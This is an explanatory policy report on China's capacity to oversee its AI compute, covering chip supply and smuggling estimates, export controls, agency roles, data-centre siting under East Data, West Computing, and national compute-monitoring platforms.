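# China's capacity to oversee its own AI compute

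## What overseeing AI compute means, and who could do it in China

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Governments that want some say over advanced AI take an interest in these chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while the other inputs, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, housed in large buildings with a heavy power supply, and officials can trace both the chips and the electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

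Much of the AI hardware in China has come from abroad, and foreign suppliers can attach conditions to what they sell. If China made all its own accelerators, those suppliers would lose that influence, and only the Chinese government would be in a position to oversee how the chips are used. Observers disagree about whether this compute would go ungoverned or come under Beijing's control. The answer depends largely on how well Beijing can oversee the compute China already has.

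### Units and thresholds

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 is one FLOP. Training a model takes so many that people count them in powers of ten. For example, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives this example and compares a total of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

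A PFLOPS is a unit of computing speed equal to 10^15 floating-point operations per second. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Huawei's Ascend 950DT runs at 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of an H100. It reaches 2 PFLOPS with less precise 4-bit numbers, so a speed means little unless the precision is stated. China's official statistic, intelligent computing capacity, adds up the nominal speed of the country's accelerators at 16-bit precision. If the 950DT runs half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, 1,000 of them would add about 500 PFLOPS to the national figure.

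A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP used in training above which a model or its developer falls under a legal duty, such as reporting the training run or testing the model for dangerous abilities. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a Chinese draft export rule of 2026, the duty would cover a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but not one trained with 6 × 10^25.

If a developer ran 30,000 Ascend 950DTs at 40 per cent of their nominal speed, they would perform 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations after about 96 days. The 40 per cent is an assumption, but chips do spend much of their time waiting for data. With 3,000 chips the same run would take more than two and a half years, so reaching 10^26 operations requires deliberate planning and a large facility.

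Lawmakers like to measure training compute because a developer can estimate the total before training starts and a regulator can check it afterwards. The United States put a threshold into an executive order in 2023, since revoked, and the European Union wrote one into its AI Act the following year. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months, so a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today might need a quarter of that in eighteen months and fall below the threshold. The article therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. It also points out that running a popular model can, over time, use far more compute than training it did. That work can be spread over many sites, so it is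 harder to monitor than a few enormous training runs.

### Conditions that travel with a chip

American export policy is the clearest example of what a supplier can demand. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with better memory. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) included a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, screening procedures for the Chinese buyers and third-party testing of the chips in the United States.

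A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers how customers use chips after the sale. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls by renting American chips in third countries. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that, unusually, the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve such a customer.

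All this has little effect on a chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese foundry makes and a Chinese company uses in China. Foreign governments would keep some leverage further up the supply chain, where CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies photolithography equipment and memory as the hard bottlenecks. But withholding lithography machines only limits how many chips China can produce, and doesn't give foreign governments control over how any of those chips are used.

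Today's licence conditions have limited reach because they bind only buyers who apply for licences. Smugglers don't apply, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. A Chinese supply chain would therefore end an influence that buyers can already evade and that covers only part of the stock of chips.

### How much of its compute China makes

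By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Analysts compare chips of different strength by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same speed on paper. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature.

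A good part of that output also depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. In Epoch AI's breakdown, 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply. Another 430,000 are older models whose memory Huawei stockpiled from Samsung before American controls tightened in December 2024, or obtained from smugglers in 2025. Of the remaining 320,000, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and the rest use smuggled HBM. In the same model, the stockpile runs out this year, and Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. These estimates understate national output because they leave out Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers, though those designers compete for the same scarce memory.

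Legal imports were supposed to fill much of the gap, but most have not arrived. In March, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new American licensing rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had come in by indirect routes. Even if all ten Chinese buyers approved by Washington got 10,000 chips each, the total would be a tenth of IFP's upper estimate.

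The H200 matches the H100 in raw speed, so the chips Beijing held up in Hong Kong amount to about two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China, at least for now. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said so in November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Sales of these chips to China had come to $2.4 billion in the preceding quarter. That figure is a poor measure of what reached Chinese data centres because it covers all licensed Hopper products and may include chips sitting in Hong Kong warehouses. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

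The research firm TrendForce expected in December 2025 that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. By August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) had raised that forecast to nearly 90 per cent. A country that keeps foreign chips out will have a high domestic share however few chips it makes, so the forecast does not show that China is close to self-sufficiency. Chinese firms plainly want more chips than they can get at home. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allow, CNA reported, citing Reuters.

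Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up for undetected cases. The second estimated how many vendors were selling smuggled chips inside China and how much each one sold. The two methods gave reassuringly similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but the estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is ever detected, which could be anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

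No comparable estimate covers 2026. CNA reported that a server with eight H200s cost about three times as much on the unofficial market in October as a year earlier. The higher price could mean that fewer chips are getting through, or only that demand has grown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites the wide range of its own estimate as a reason for Washington to seek information about cloud providers' operations.

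So China is some way from supplying its own AI chips, and probably furthest for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese officials seem to accept this shortfall. In July they reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. A training-compute threshold would therefore apply largely to work done on foreign chips for some time.

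### Who does what in Beijing and the provinces

No single body in China is in charge of compute. The work is divided roughly as follows.

| Body | Main job | Where it touches compute |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, with the National Data Administration under it | Economic planning; data policy | Where large data centres go and how they connect |
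| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry and telecoms | Chipmakers and data centre operators |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Online content and services | Algorithms and AI services offered to the public |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Foreign trade | China's export controls and its answers to other countries' |
| Provincial governments | Local growth and administration | Subsidies, sites and dealings with local firms |

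Influence over AI policy shifts among these agencies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The science ministry led AI policy after 2017, but the CAC displaced it from 2020, during crackdowns on technology companies. The NDRC gained influence after ChatGPT appeared while the economy was faltering. It signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and the order of signatures reflects influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. By 2025, China had strong AI companies but a weak economy, which pointed policy in different directions, and Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which way it would go.

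MOFCOM's role is visible mainly in disputes with Washington. In November 2026, it threatened countermeasures after the latest American restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It is unclear from the reporting which body is holding up the H200s in Hong Kong. Neither MIIT nor the NDRC answered requests for comment.

Provincial governments promote the AI industry as well as supervising it. They have competed for AI companies with research parks and generous subsidies since 2017, and an official whose career depends on attracting data centres has little reason to look hard for problems there. But a provincial government can be intrusive when it wants to be. Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly screens investors before they can meet the company's leaders and has told headhunters not to approach DeepSeek's staff.

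### Four questions

State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, issue binding orders and have them carried out. For any Chinese measure on compute, we can ask whether it helps the government learn what is happening, whether it is binding and whether it is carried out. We can also ask what the measure is for.

Government officials may know where a data centre is and how many accelerators it holds without knowing whether its chips are training a model, running one for customers or sitting idle.

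Some of an overseer's powers to give orders rest on published rules. Others are exercised through informal guidance, where officials instruct firms without publishing a rule, as in Zhejiang's message to the headhunters. Such guidance is quick and flexible, but outsiders have trouble confirming that it exists.

Chinese regulations can include requirements that no one enforces. For example, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan count among the provisions too vague to enforce.

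The aim of overseeing AI compute may be safety, meaning the prevention of serious accidents and misuse, but it may also be information control, industrial policy or national security. Foreign governments that worry about dangerous models gain little from an inspector who only checks what a chatbot says about Tiananmen. However, a system built for one purpose may later serve another.

The H200 affair showed that Beijing can see and stop a large declared consignment, and the 600,000 chips in storage are good evidence that it enforces its wishes on the country's biggest companies. But small lots still reach the mainland through intermediaries. The order seems to consist of withheld approvals and private messages to firms. CNA reports that Beijing is reluctant to depend more heavily on American technology, which is a concern about industrial policy and security rather than safety.

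## How East Data, West Computing decides where data centres are built

Since 2022, the Chinese government has tried to steer where companies build data centres through a programme called East Data, West Computing. Most demand for computing comes from eastern cities, where land and electricity are expensive, while the north and west have cooler weather and plenty of wind and solar power. The programme aims to send data west for processing. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares it to earlier schemes that carried water, electricity and gas across the country.

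The NDRC first raised the idea of East Data, West Computing in 2020. According to Liu (2021), its May 2021 implementation plan set nine tasks, including securing the energy supply and monitoring energy use. The programme officially launched on 17 February 2022 with eight computing hubs and ten clusters, which are the zones inside the hubs where the government wants large data centres to be built.

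| Hub | Clusters | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Services that need a fast response |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Services that need a fast response |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Services that need a fast response |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Services that need a fast response |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Work that can wait, storage and backup |
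| Guizhou | Gui'an | Work that can wait, storage and backup |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Work that can wait, storage and backup |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Work that can wait, storage and backup |

China Daily (2022) described this division of labour at the launch, giving telemedicine as an example of a service that needs a fast response. A standards official said in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) that model training, like film rendering, could wait in a queue. So a programme that planners designed around energy should, if it works, also concentrate much of the country's model training in four fairly remote regions.

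### From designation to a working data centre

The central government picks the regions. *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth* (Fan, 2022) reports that the NDRC and three other central departments approved four of the hubs in a single announcement. *From scale to strength* (Sun, 2026) lists the criteria as energy, local industry, market maturity and climate.

Designating hubs does not oblige anyone to build in them. The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 action plan for greener data centres, includes "rigid constraints" on where data centres are built, but only gives the hub clusters priority for large new sites. Under the plan, cities should not "in principle" plan more large data centres if those that have been open for over a year have fewer than half their racks in use. The words "in principle" leave local officials room to make exceptions.

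A company then needs land, and because the state owns all urban land in China, it has to deal with a local government. Few local governments are likely to refuse. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which some major cities have lost investments to towns and counties.

The energy review is the legal permit in this process that officials can refuse. Under NDRC measures in force since 1 September 2025, nobody may start building a project that has skipped or failed the review, according to Lexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The Inner Mongolia government's version of the measures, *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), also forbids owners to operate such a project if they have already built it. A company needs a favourable opinion before it starts building, while a government-funded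 project needs one before its feasibility study is submitted.

Reviewers examine a project's expected energy use, energy efficiency and carbon emissions. Officials can then roughly estimate how many chips the site can hold, but the review does not cover what the chips will compute.

Under the NDRC's 2016 *固定资产投资项目节能审查办法*, which has since been replaced, provincial authorities reviewed any project using the energy of 5,000 tonnes of coal or more a year. That is about 41 million kilowatt-hours, or a steady draw of 4.6 megawatts, which would run about 3,000 H100s if each takes roughly 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. A company assembling tens of thousands of accelerators for a training run would have been far above that threshold.

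The reviews are weak because the governments that conduct them also want the investment. The Inner Mongolia government's draft rules, *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), assign the reviews to the development and approval departments of governments within the region. The 2024 action plan adds to the pressure to approve by directing localities to speed up reviews for AI data centres that belong to the national layout. Reviewers are therefore least likely to refuse the sites that matter most to AI.

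Officials do check some projects afterwards. In late 2025 the city of Beijing inspected a random selection for compliance with the energy review. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists two data centre projects that inspectors checked online on 2 December, finding no violations at either. Two online checks in the capital are weak evidence about whether projects in Gansu or Ningxia comply.

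Beijing may have gained the power this year to reject large data centre projects directly, instead of relying on provincial reviewers to do so. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Bloomberg article, large projects now need central approval before construction starts. The summary doesn't name the rule, so it is unclear which projects count as large or which ministry decides.

An approved site still needs electricity, and in some regions a grid connection takes longer than the building work. A private supply is one way to avoid that delay. People's Daily describes a 500-megawatt solar plant in Zhongwei, commissioned in May 2026, that feeds a data centre directly. Its expected output of 970 million kilowatt-hours a year averages about 111 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre running at full capacity would need about nine such plants. Under standards set by the action plan, more than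 80 per cent of the electricity at new hub sites should be green, and cooling and other overheads may add no more than a fifth to what the computing equipment uses.

Finance is the loosest of the controls. Hanso reports that the central budget and very long-term treasury bonds pay for national data infrastructure, but companies supply most of the investment. Provinces compete by offering discounts, and Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia for large facilities that use domestic chips. The government can attach conditions to that money, but a company rich enough to do without it has little reason to accept them.

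Safety plays little part in these decisions. Legal scholars cited in a 2026 Legal Daily article on using law to improve the development of compute (*以法治保障算力高质量发展*) complain that existing rules mostly promote growth and barely address risks.

### What 80 per cent in the hubs means

By the end of March 2026 China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, more than 80 per cent of it in the eight hubs, according to official figures in CGTN (2026). The share has probably been near that level for some time. China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports 620,000 PFLOPS in the hubs in August 2025, which is 79 per cent of the national total of 788,000 that Tao gives for June of that year.

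The hubs' high share doesn't show that computing has moved west, or that companies have built inside the ten clusters. The hubs are very large, and they include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, where technology companies would have put many of their data centres anyway.

The data centres companies are building now are better evidence of a westward shift. More than half of China's data centre projects are in the north and northwest, according to research by BloombergNEF, an energy analysis firm, cited in Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*. The firm expects that region to have the largest share of capacity by 2028. DeepSeek and Z.AI, another leading AI developer, are each building sites of a gigawatt or more there. Limits on energy use and high electricity prices will hold back construction in the Yangtze delta, so the policy seems to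 work partly by making it harder to build in the east.

If the biggest training runs end up in a handful of regions, inspection would be easier, because a small team could in principle visit every site capable of hosting one.

But China still has many data centres to monitor. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000, belonging to over 60 operators, with a combined capacity above 24 gigawatts, and notes that published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15. Beijing is better informed than outside analysts, since its monitoring platform covered about 72 per cent of intelligent computing capacity in March. However, the geographic concentration of data centres does not help it tell what the chips are being used for.

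Up to a fifth of the capacity lies outside the hubs. That could be as much as 376,000 PFLOPS, or about 376,000 H100s, since an H100 delivers roughly 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. ByteDance has a campus planned for up to 15,604 server cabinets in Datong, in Shanxi province, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*. Shanxi is not part of any hub, and neither is Xinjiang, where the city of Chongqing is supporting a computing base under its municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). The plan also sets Chongqing's own target of 100,000 PFLOPS by 2027.

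Technology could also make location matter less. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a state-backed research centre in Nanjing, has reported tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training at a single site. Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* relays the claim from an article in which Liu was arguing for a national computing network, so it warrants some caution. If the result holds for large models, a developer could split a training run among several sites that would not stand out individually. The developer would still need very fast lines between them, and the state telecom companies are the country's main network providers.

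### Who owns and runs the sites

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three state telecom operators, are the most widespread investors. In Hanso's list of investors by hub, China Telecom appears in six of the eight hubs, and at least one of the three companies appears in every hub except Ningxia. The central government owns all three, so it can instruct them without writing a regulation.

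Local governments build data centres through platform companies, state-owned firms that borrow and invest on their behalf. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, towns and businesses in the region, owned 37 data centres in 2025 and was building ten more.

Private companies have invested heavily in their own sites, including Alibaba in Zhangjiakou, ByteDance in Wuhu and the Greater Bay Area, and Tencent in Guizhou and Ningxia. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had moved into Inner Mongolia, with combined investments of over 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Direct investment in all eight hubs had totalled only 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024. The two figures may not measure the same things, but they suggest private firms have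 become much more important to the programme since its early years.

The company whose name is on a data centre often isn't the one using the chips. Landlords such as VNET (21Vianet in Hanso's list) provide space and power, and their tenants decide what to run. Everlyn and colleagues find that the largest tenant leases a fifth of national capacity, or about 5 gigawatts. An official asking about training runs would learn more from that tenant than from dozens of its landlords.

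### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was preparing to take a much larger part in building data centres. According to unnamed sources in *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. At least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers, and a single network would link the sites by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital.

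This would considerably strengthen Beijing's oversight, because state operators would hold the chips and could report on their use. But the plan does not cover private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the new network would work alongside their data centres. The sum is also modest by American standards. Spread evenly, it comes to about $59 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the $725 billion that Bloomberg says leading American technology companies will spend in 2026.

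*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, points out that officials had mentioned the same amount 18 months earlier, in January 2025, when they projected that new data infrastructure guidelines would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium is right about the number, but the earlier figure was a forecast of total investment, while the buildout is a spending plan that relies on government debt and favours domestic chips.

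The NDRC's public statements since then point towards a smaller role for the state. On 18 June, nine days after Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson said market forces would play a decisive role in the network while the NDRC provided coordination and guidance, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). At the end of July, the NDRC forecast 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030 and said computing relied mainly on investment by enterprises. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports the NDRC's comment that this would leave enormous room for private capital.

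These accounts conflict less than they appear to. China Mobile is a state-owned enterprise, so "enterprise investment" can include a lot of state money, and the 4 trillion yuan could cover Bloomberg's 2 trillion plus spending by private firms. The funding is harder to reconcile, because a network financed mainly with state bonds does not rely mainly on enterprises. The draft may have changed after June, or Bloomberg's sources may have described only the public part of a larger programme.

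The plan does not appear to have been published in the form Bloomberg described. The closest official document is a set of guidelines on an integrated national computing network, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, released in October. Ginger River's brief mention of the guidelines does not include the 2 trillion yuan budget, the 80 per cent quota or the assignment of sites to state operators. Until an official text confirms those terms, they are best treated as a proposal.

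### Idle data centres as a test of control

If provinces keep building data centres that nobody uses, Beijing does not have firm control over them. Use is usually measured by rack occupancy, the share of a data centre's cabinets that hold equipment. The 2024 action plan aimed for at least 60 per cent nationwide by the end of 2025. The figure was 71.4 per cent by the end of June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), so on paper the policy succeeded.

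Some western clusters looked much worse. In May 2025 a Beijing telecommunications association put occupancy in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei at 34 to 41 per cent, Hanso reports. Many western sites were storing data instead of processing it, partly because the connection to the east was expensive. A private line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, three-quarters of the total bill for some tasks.

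Those occupancy rates were below 50 per cent, the level under which a city is supposed to stop planning large data centres, but the rule did not noticeably slow Qingyang. Its capacity rose from about 50,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2024 to over 110,000 a year later, and it planned 22 more data centre buildings for 2026. Demand may have caught up, since People's Daily found China Mobile's racks there running at full capacity this June, or officials may never have meant the limit to stop a national hub.

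Other local governments have been just as ambitious. Zhongwei aims to reach 800,000 PFLOPS by 2027, slightly more than all of China had in June 2025. Hanso found this target in Ningxia government documents but doubts that it is feasible.

In October, Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, a city in the Inner Mongolia hub, and warned against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. udn's *習近平赴內蒙古考察 要求搞好「算力中心」建設* reports that he also called the programme an important decision of the Party leadership and asked for the remaining projects to be finished on schedule.

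*Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, followed on 25 November with a blunter account. It said many localities had rushed to secure land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry, according to etnet's *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026). Their platform companies bought mid- and low-end chips without considering who would use them, and large AI models have since outgrown the hardware. The commentary also mentions the high cost of adapting software to these chips, a common complaint about Chinese accelerators, although etnet's summary does not say who made the chips.

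Local officials were overeager, but they were doing roughly what Beijing had asked rather than defying it. Tao notes that the central government had endorsed building moderately ahead of demand and encouraged localities to speed up construction with subsidies. More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres by November 2025, and Beijing was slow to restrain them.

The number of empty racks is also a poor guide to how many AI chips are idle. Everlyn and colleagues call the belief that China's data centres are empty a "lazy" assumption. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, told *The Korea Times* that many older buildings cannot house AI servers and would be costly to convert, so vacancy can be high even when suitable space is short. *Study Times* likewise says that the big internet companies are running their advanced chips at full load. The waste seems to be concentrated in conventional data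 centres and in the AI centres of local platform companies.

Beijing therefore seems to have more influence over where provinces build data centres than over how many they build or what they put inside. Financial constraints may limit construction more effectively than planning rules. Zhongwei now rewards data centre builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment. *Study Times* warned that failed centres could put lasting pressure on local state-owned capital, and many local governments have little money to spare. Officially, they still had 6.5 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2025, down from 14.3 trillion two years earlier because Beijing has been replacing it with official bonds.

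## The national monitoring platform and what it shows Beijing

Officials need readings from inside data centres to know which ones are idle. China has two national systems for collecting these readings. One is a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, and it serves the computing hubs. MIIT, the industry ministry, built the other with its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Both exist mainly to help customers find spare computing capacity anywhere in the country.

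### How a data centre connects to the Shenzhen platform

A screen at Pengcheng Laboratory displays real-time data on computing resources across China, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the network's ecosystem, told Wang and Wu that the system provides data on the location, workload and utilisation of computing capacity. Deng called it the eyes of the network, since nobody can sensibly send work to a data centre without knowing its free capacity.

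The platform covers the ten clusters within the hubs and some sites outside them. CGTN reported from a conference in Fuzhou that the connected sites had about 72 per cent of the country's intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS.

Sites with different hardware and owners need common standards to produce comparable reports. A national committee on data standards, TC609, has issued nine technical documents for the computing network. A draft specification for monitoring platforms, the Guangxi E-Commerce Enterprise Federation's *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), describes in more detail how a site connects to a platform. Under the draft, the site's operator either opens an interface through which the platform can query its management software or installs a small monitoring program on its own servers. The platform then collects readings such as the load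 on the accelerators, the length of the job queue, and the type and duration of each task. It collects the most important readings at least once a minute and the others at least every five minutes. It then converts them to a common format, checks them for errors, and sends them to a higher-level monitoring centre.

The Guangxi draft is weak evidence about Shenzhen. It is a discussion paper from a trade association, and the English title on its cover belongs to a standard on clinical examinations. But it cites a TC609 document on managing and scheduling computing resources, a draft guide to building the national platform, and an MIIT notice on automated monitoring, so it is probably based on the national requirements.

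Wang and Wu mention no legal duty to connect to the Shenzhen platform and no penalty for staying out. The *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), from the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT, include compute monitoring and scheduling in their design. But they set aside 2024 to 2026 for pilots and leave full integration until 2027 or 2028. The American research centre that translated the guidelines noted that they do not identify which ministries will enforce them.

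Shanghai offers companies an incentive to connect to its computing platforms. The Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invites owners of computing capacity to become platform partners. Partners must promise to connect, report the type and amount of their capacity and provide a stable service, and in return they can reach local customers through the platforms. This suits a cloud company with chips to rent out, but a company that needs all its chips for its own models has little to gain.

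### MIIT's register and its provincial platforms

MIIT began by registering data centres. For its 2024 survey, every data centre with more than 100 standard racks had to register individually through the ministry's China Computing Power Platform, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts, enough to run about 170 H100s with their share of servers and cooling. A site able to train a leading model would be more than a hundred times larger.

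Companies in Shanghai had until 13 January 2025 to register. The NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration then ordered a joint survey of capacity as of 31 March, evidently because the first survey had not told them everything they wanted to know. Shanghai's instructions, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), covered planned and unfinished sites as well as working ones. The city asked for the number of chips and the share made in China. It made companies responsible for their own answers and said it would trace false data and hold people to account.

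Surveys go out of date quickly when capacity is growing this fast, so MIIT has been linking its platform to provincial platforms that can send data automatically. Zhu (2025) reported in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* that ten had connected by August 2025. They included Shanghai and Zhejiang, but only one of the four western hubs, Ningxia. MIIT planned to connect 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028.

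The ministry soon brought the deadline forward. In January 2026 it called for automated monitoring of all 31 provincial-level regions and of "key computing enterprises" by the end of the year, CCTV reported. By 13 September all 31 regional platforms had connected, according to Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The news agency acknowledged that China had lacked a clear count of its computing resources and that its monitoring had lagged behind events. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said officials could now count the resources and monitor how they were running.

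MIIT's platform has links to every province but not necessarily to every data centre, and the September announcement gave no percentage to compare with the 72 per cent in Shenzhen. The platform is also a marketplace, with over 2,000 computing products and more than 10,000 registered business users, up from about 1,000 users in July 2025. This growth suggests that more companies want to buy and sell computing capacity through the platform, but it is little evidence of how much of the country's hardware the platform can monitor.

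MIIT is also adding a layer of "interconnection nodes", which are regional and industry platforms where customers can find and rent capacity. It had approved 17 regional nodes by June 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). Under MIIT's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), a supplier registers with a node, receives a unique identifier for its resources and files it with the national node. Gateways use these identifiers to collect information about the resources, the platforms selling them, transfers of work between sites and the applications customers run. The regional nodes pass this information to the national node.

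Provincial telecoms regulators, which are MIIT's local arms, build the identifier and monitoring systems themselves. The plan describes this as a supervisory function and leaves the trading systems largely to companies. This comes closest to ordinary regulation of all the arrangements for monitoring compute.

### Four levels of knowledge

An official may know that a data centre exists, how busy it is, who its customers are and what they are training, each of which is harder to find out than the last. The building is visible from the road, and the operator has records of its customers, but often only the customers know what their code is doing.

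| What officials would know | Shenzhen platform | MIIT's systems | Xiamen's city platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Yes, if it has connected | Yes, above 100 standard racks | Yes, with the model of each accelerator |
| How busy it is | Yes, workload and utilisation | Yes, where automated monitoring works | Yes, hour by hour |
| Who the customer is | No public evidence | Possibly, through the interconnection nodes | Yes, by name and company code |
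| What is being trained | No public evidence | No public evidence | A broad category of use at most |

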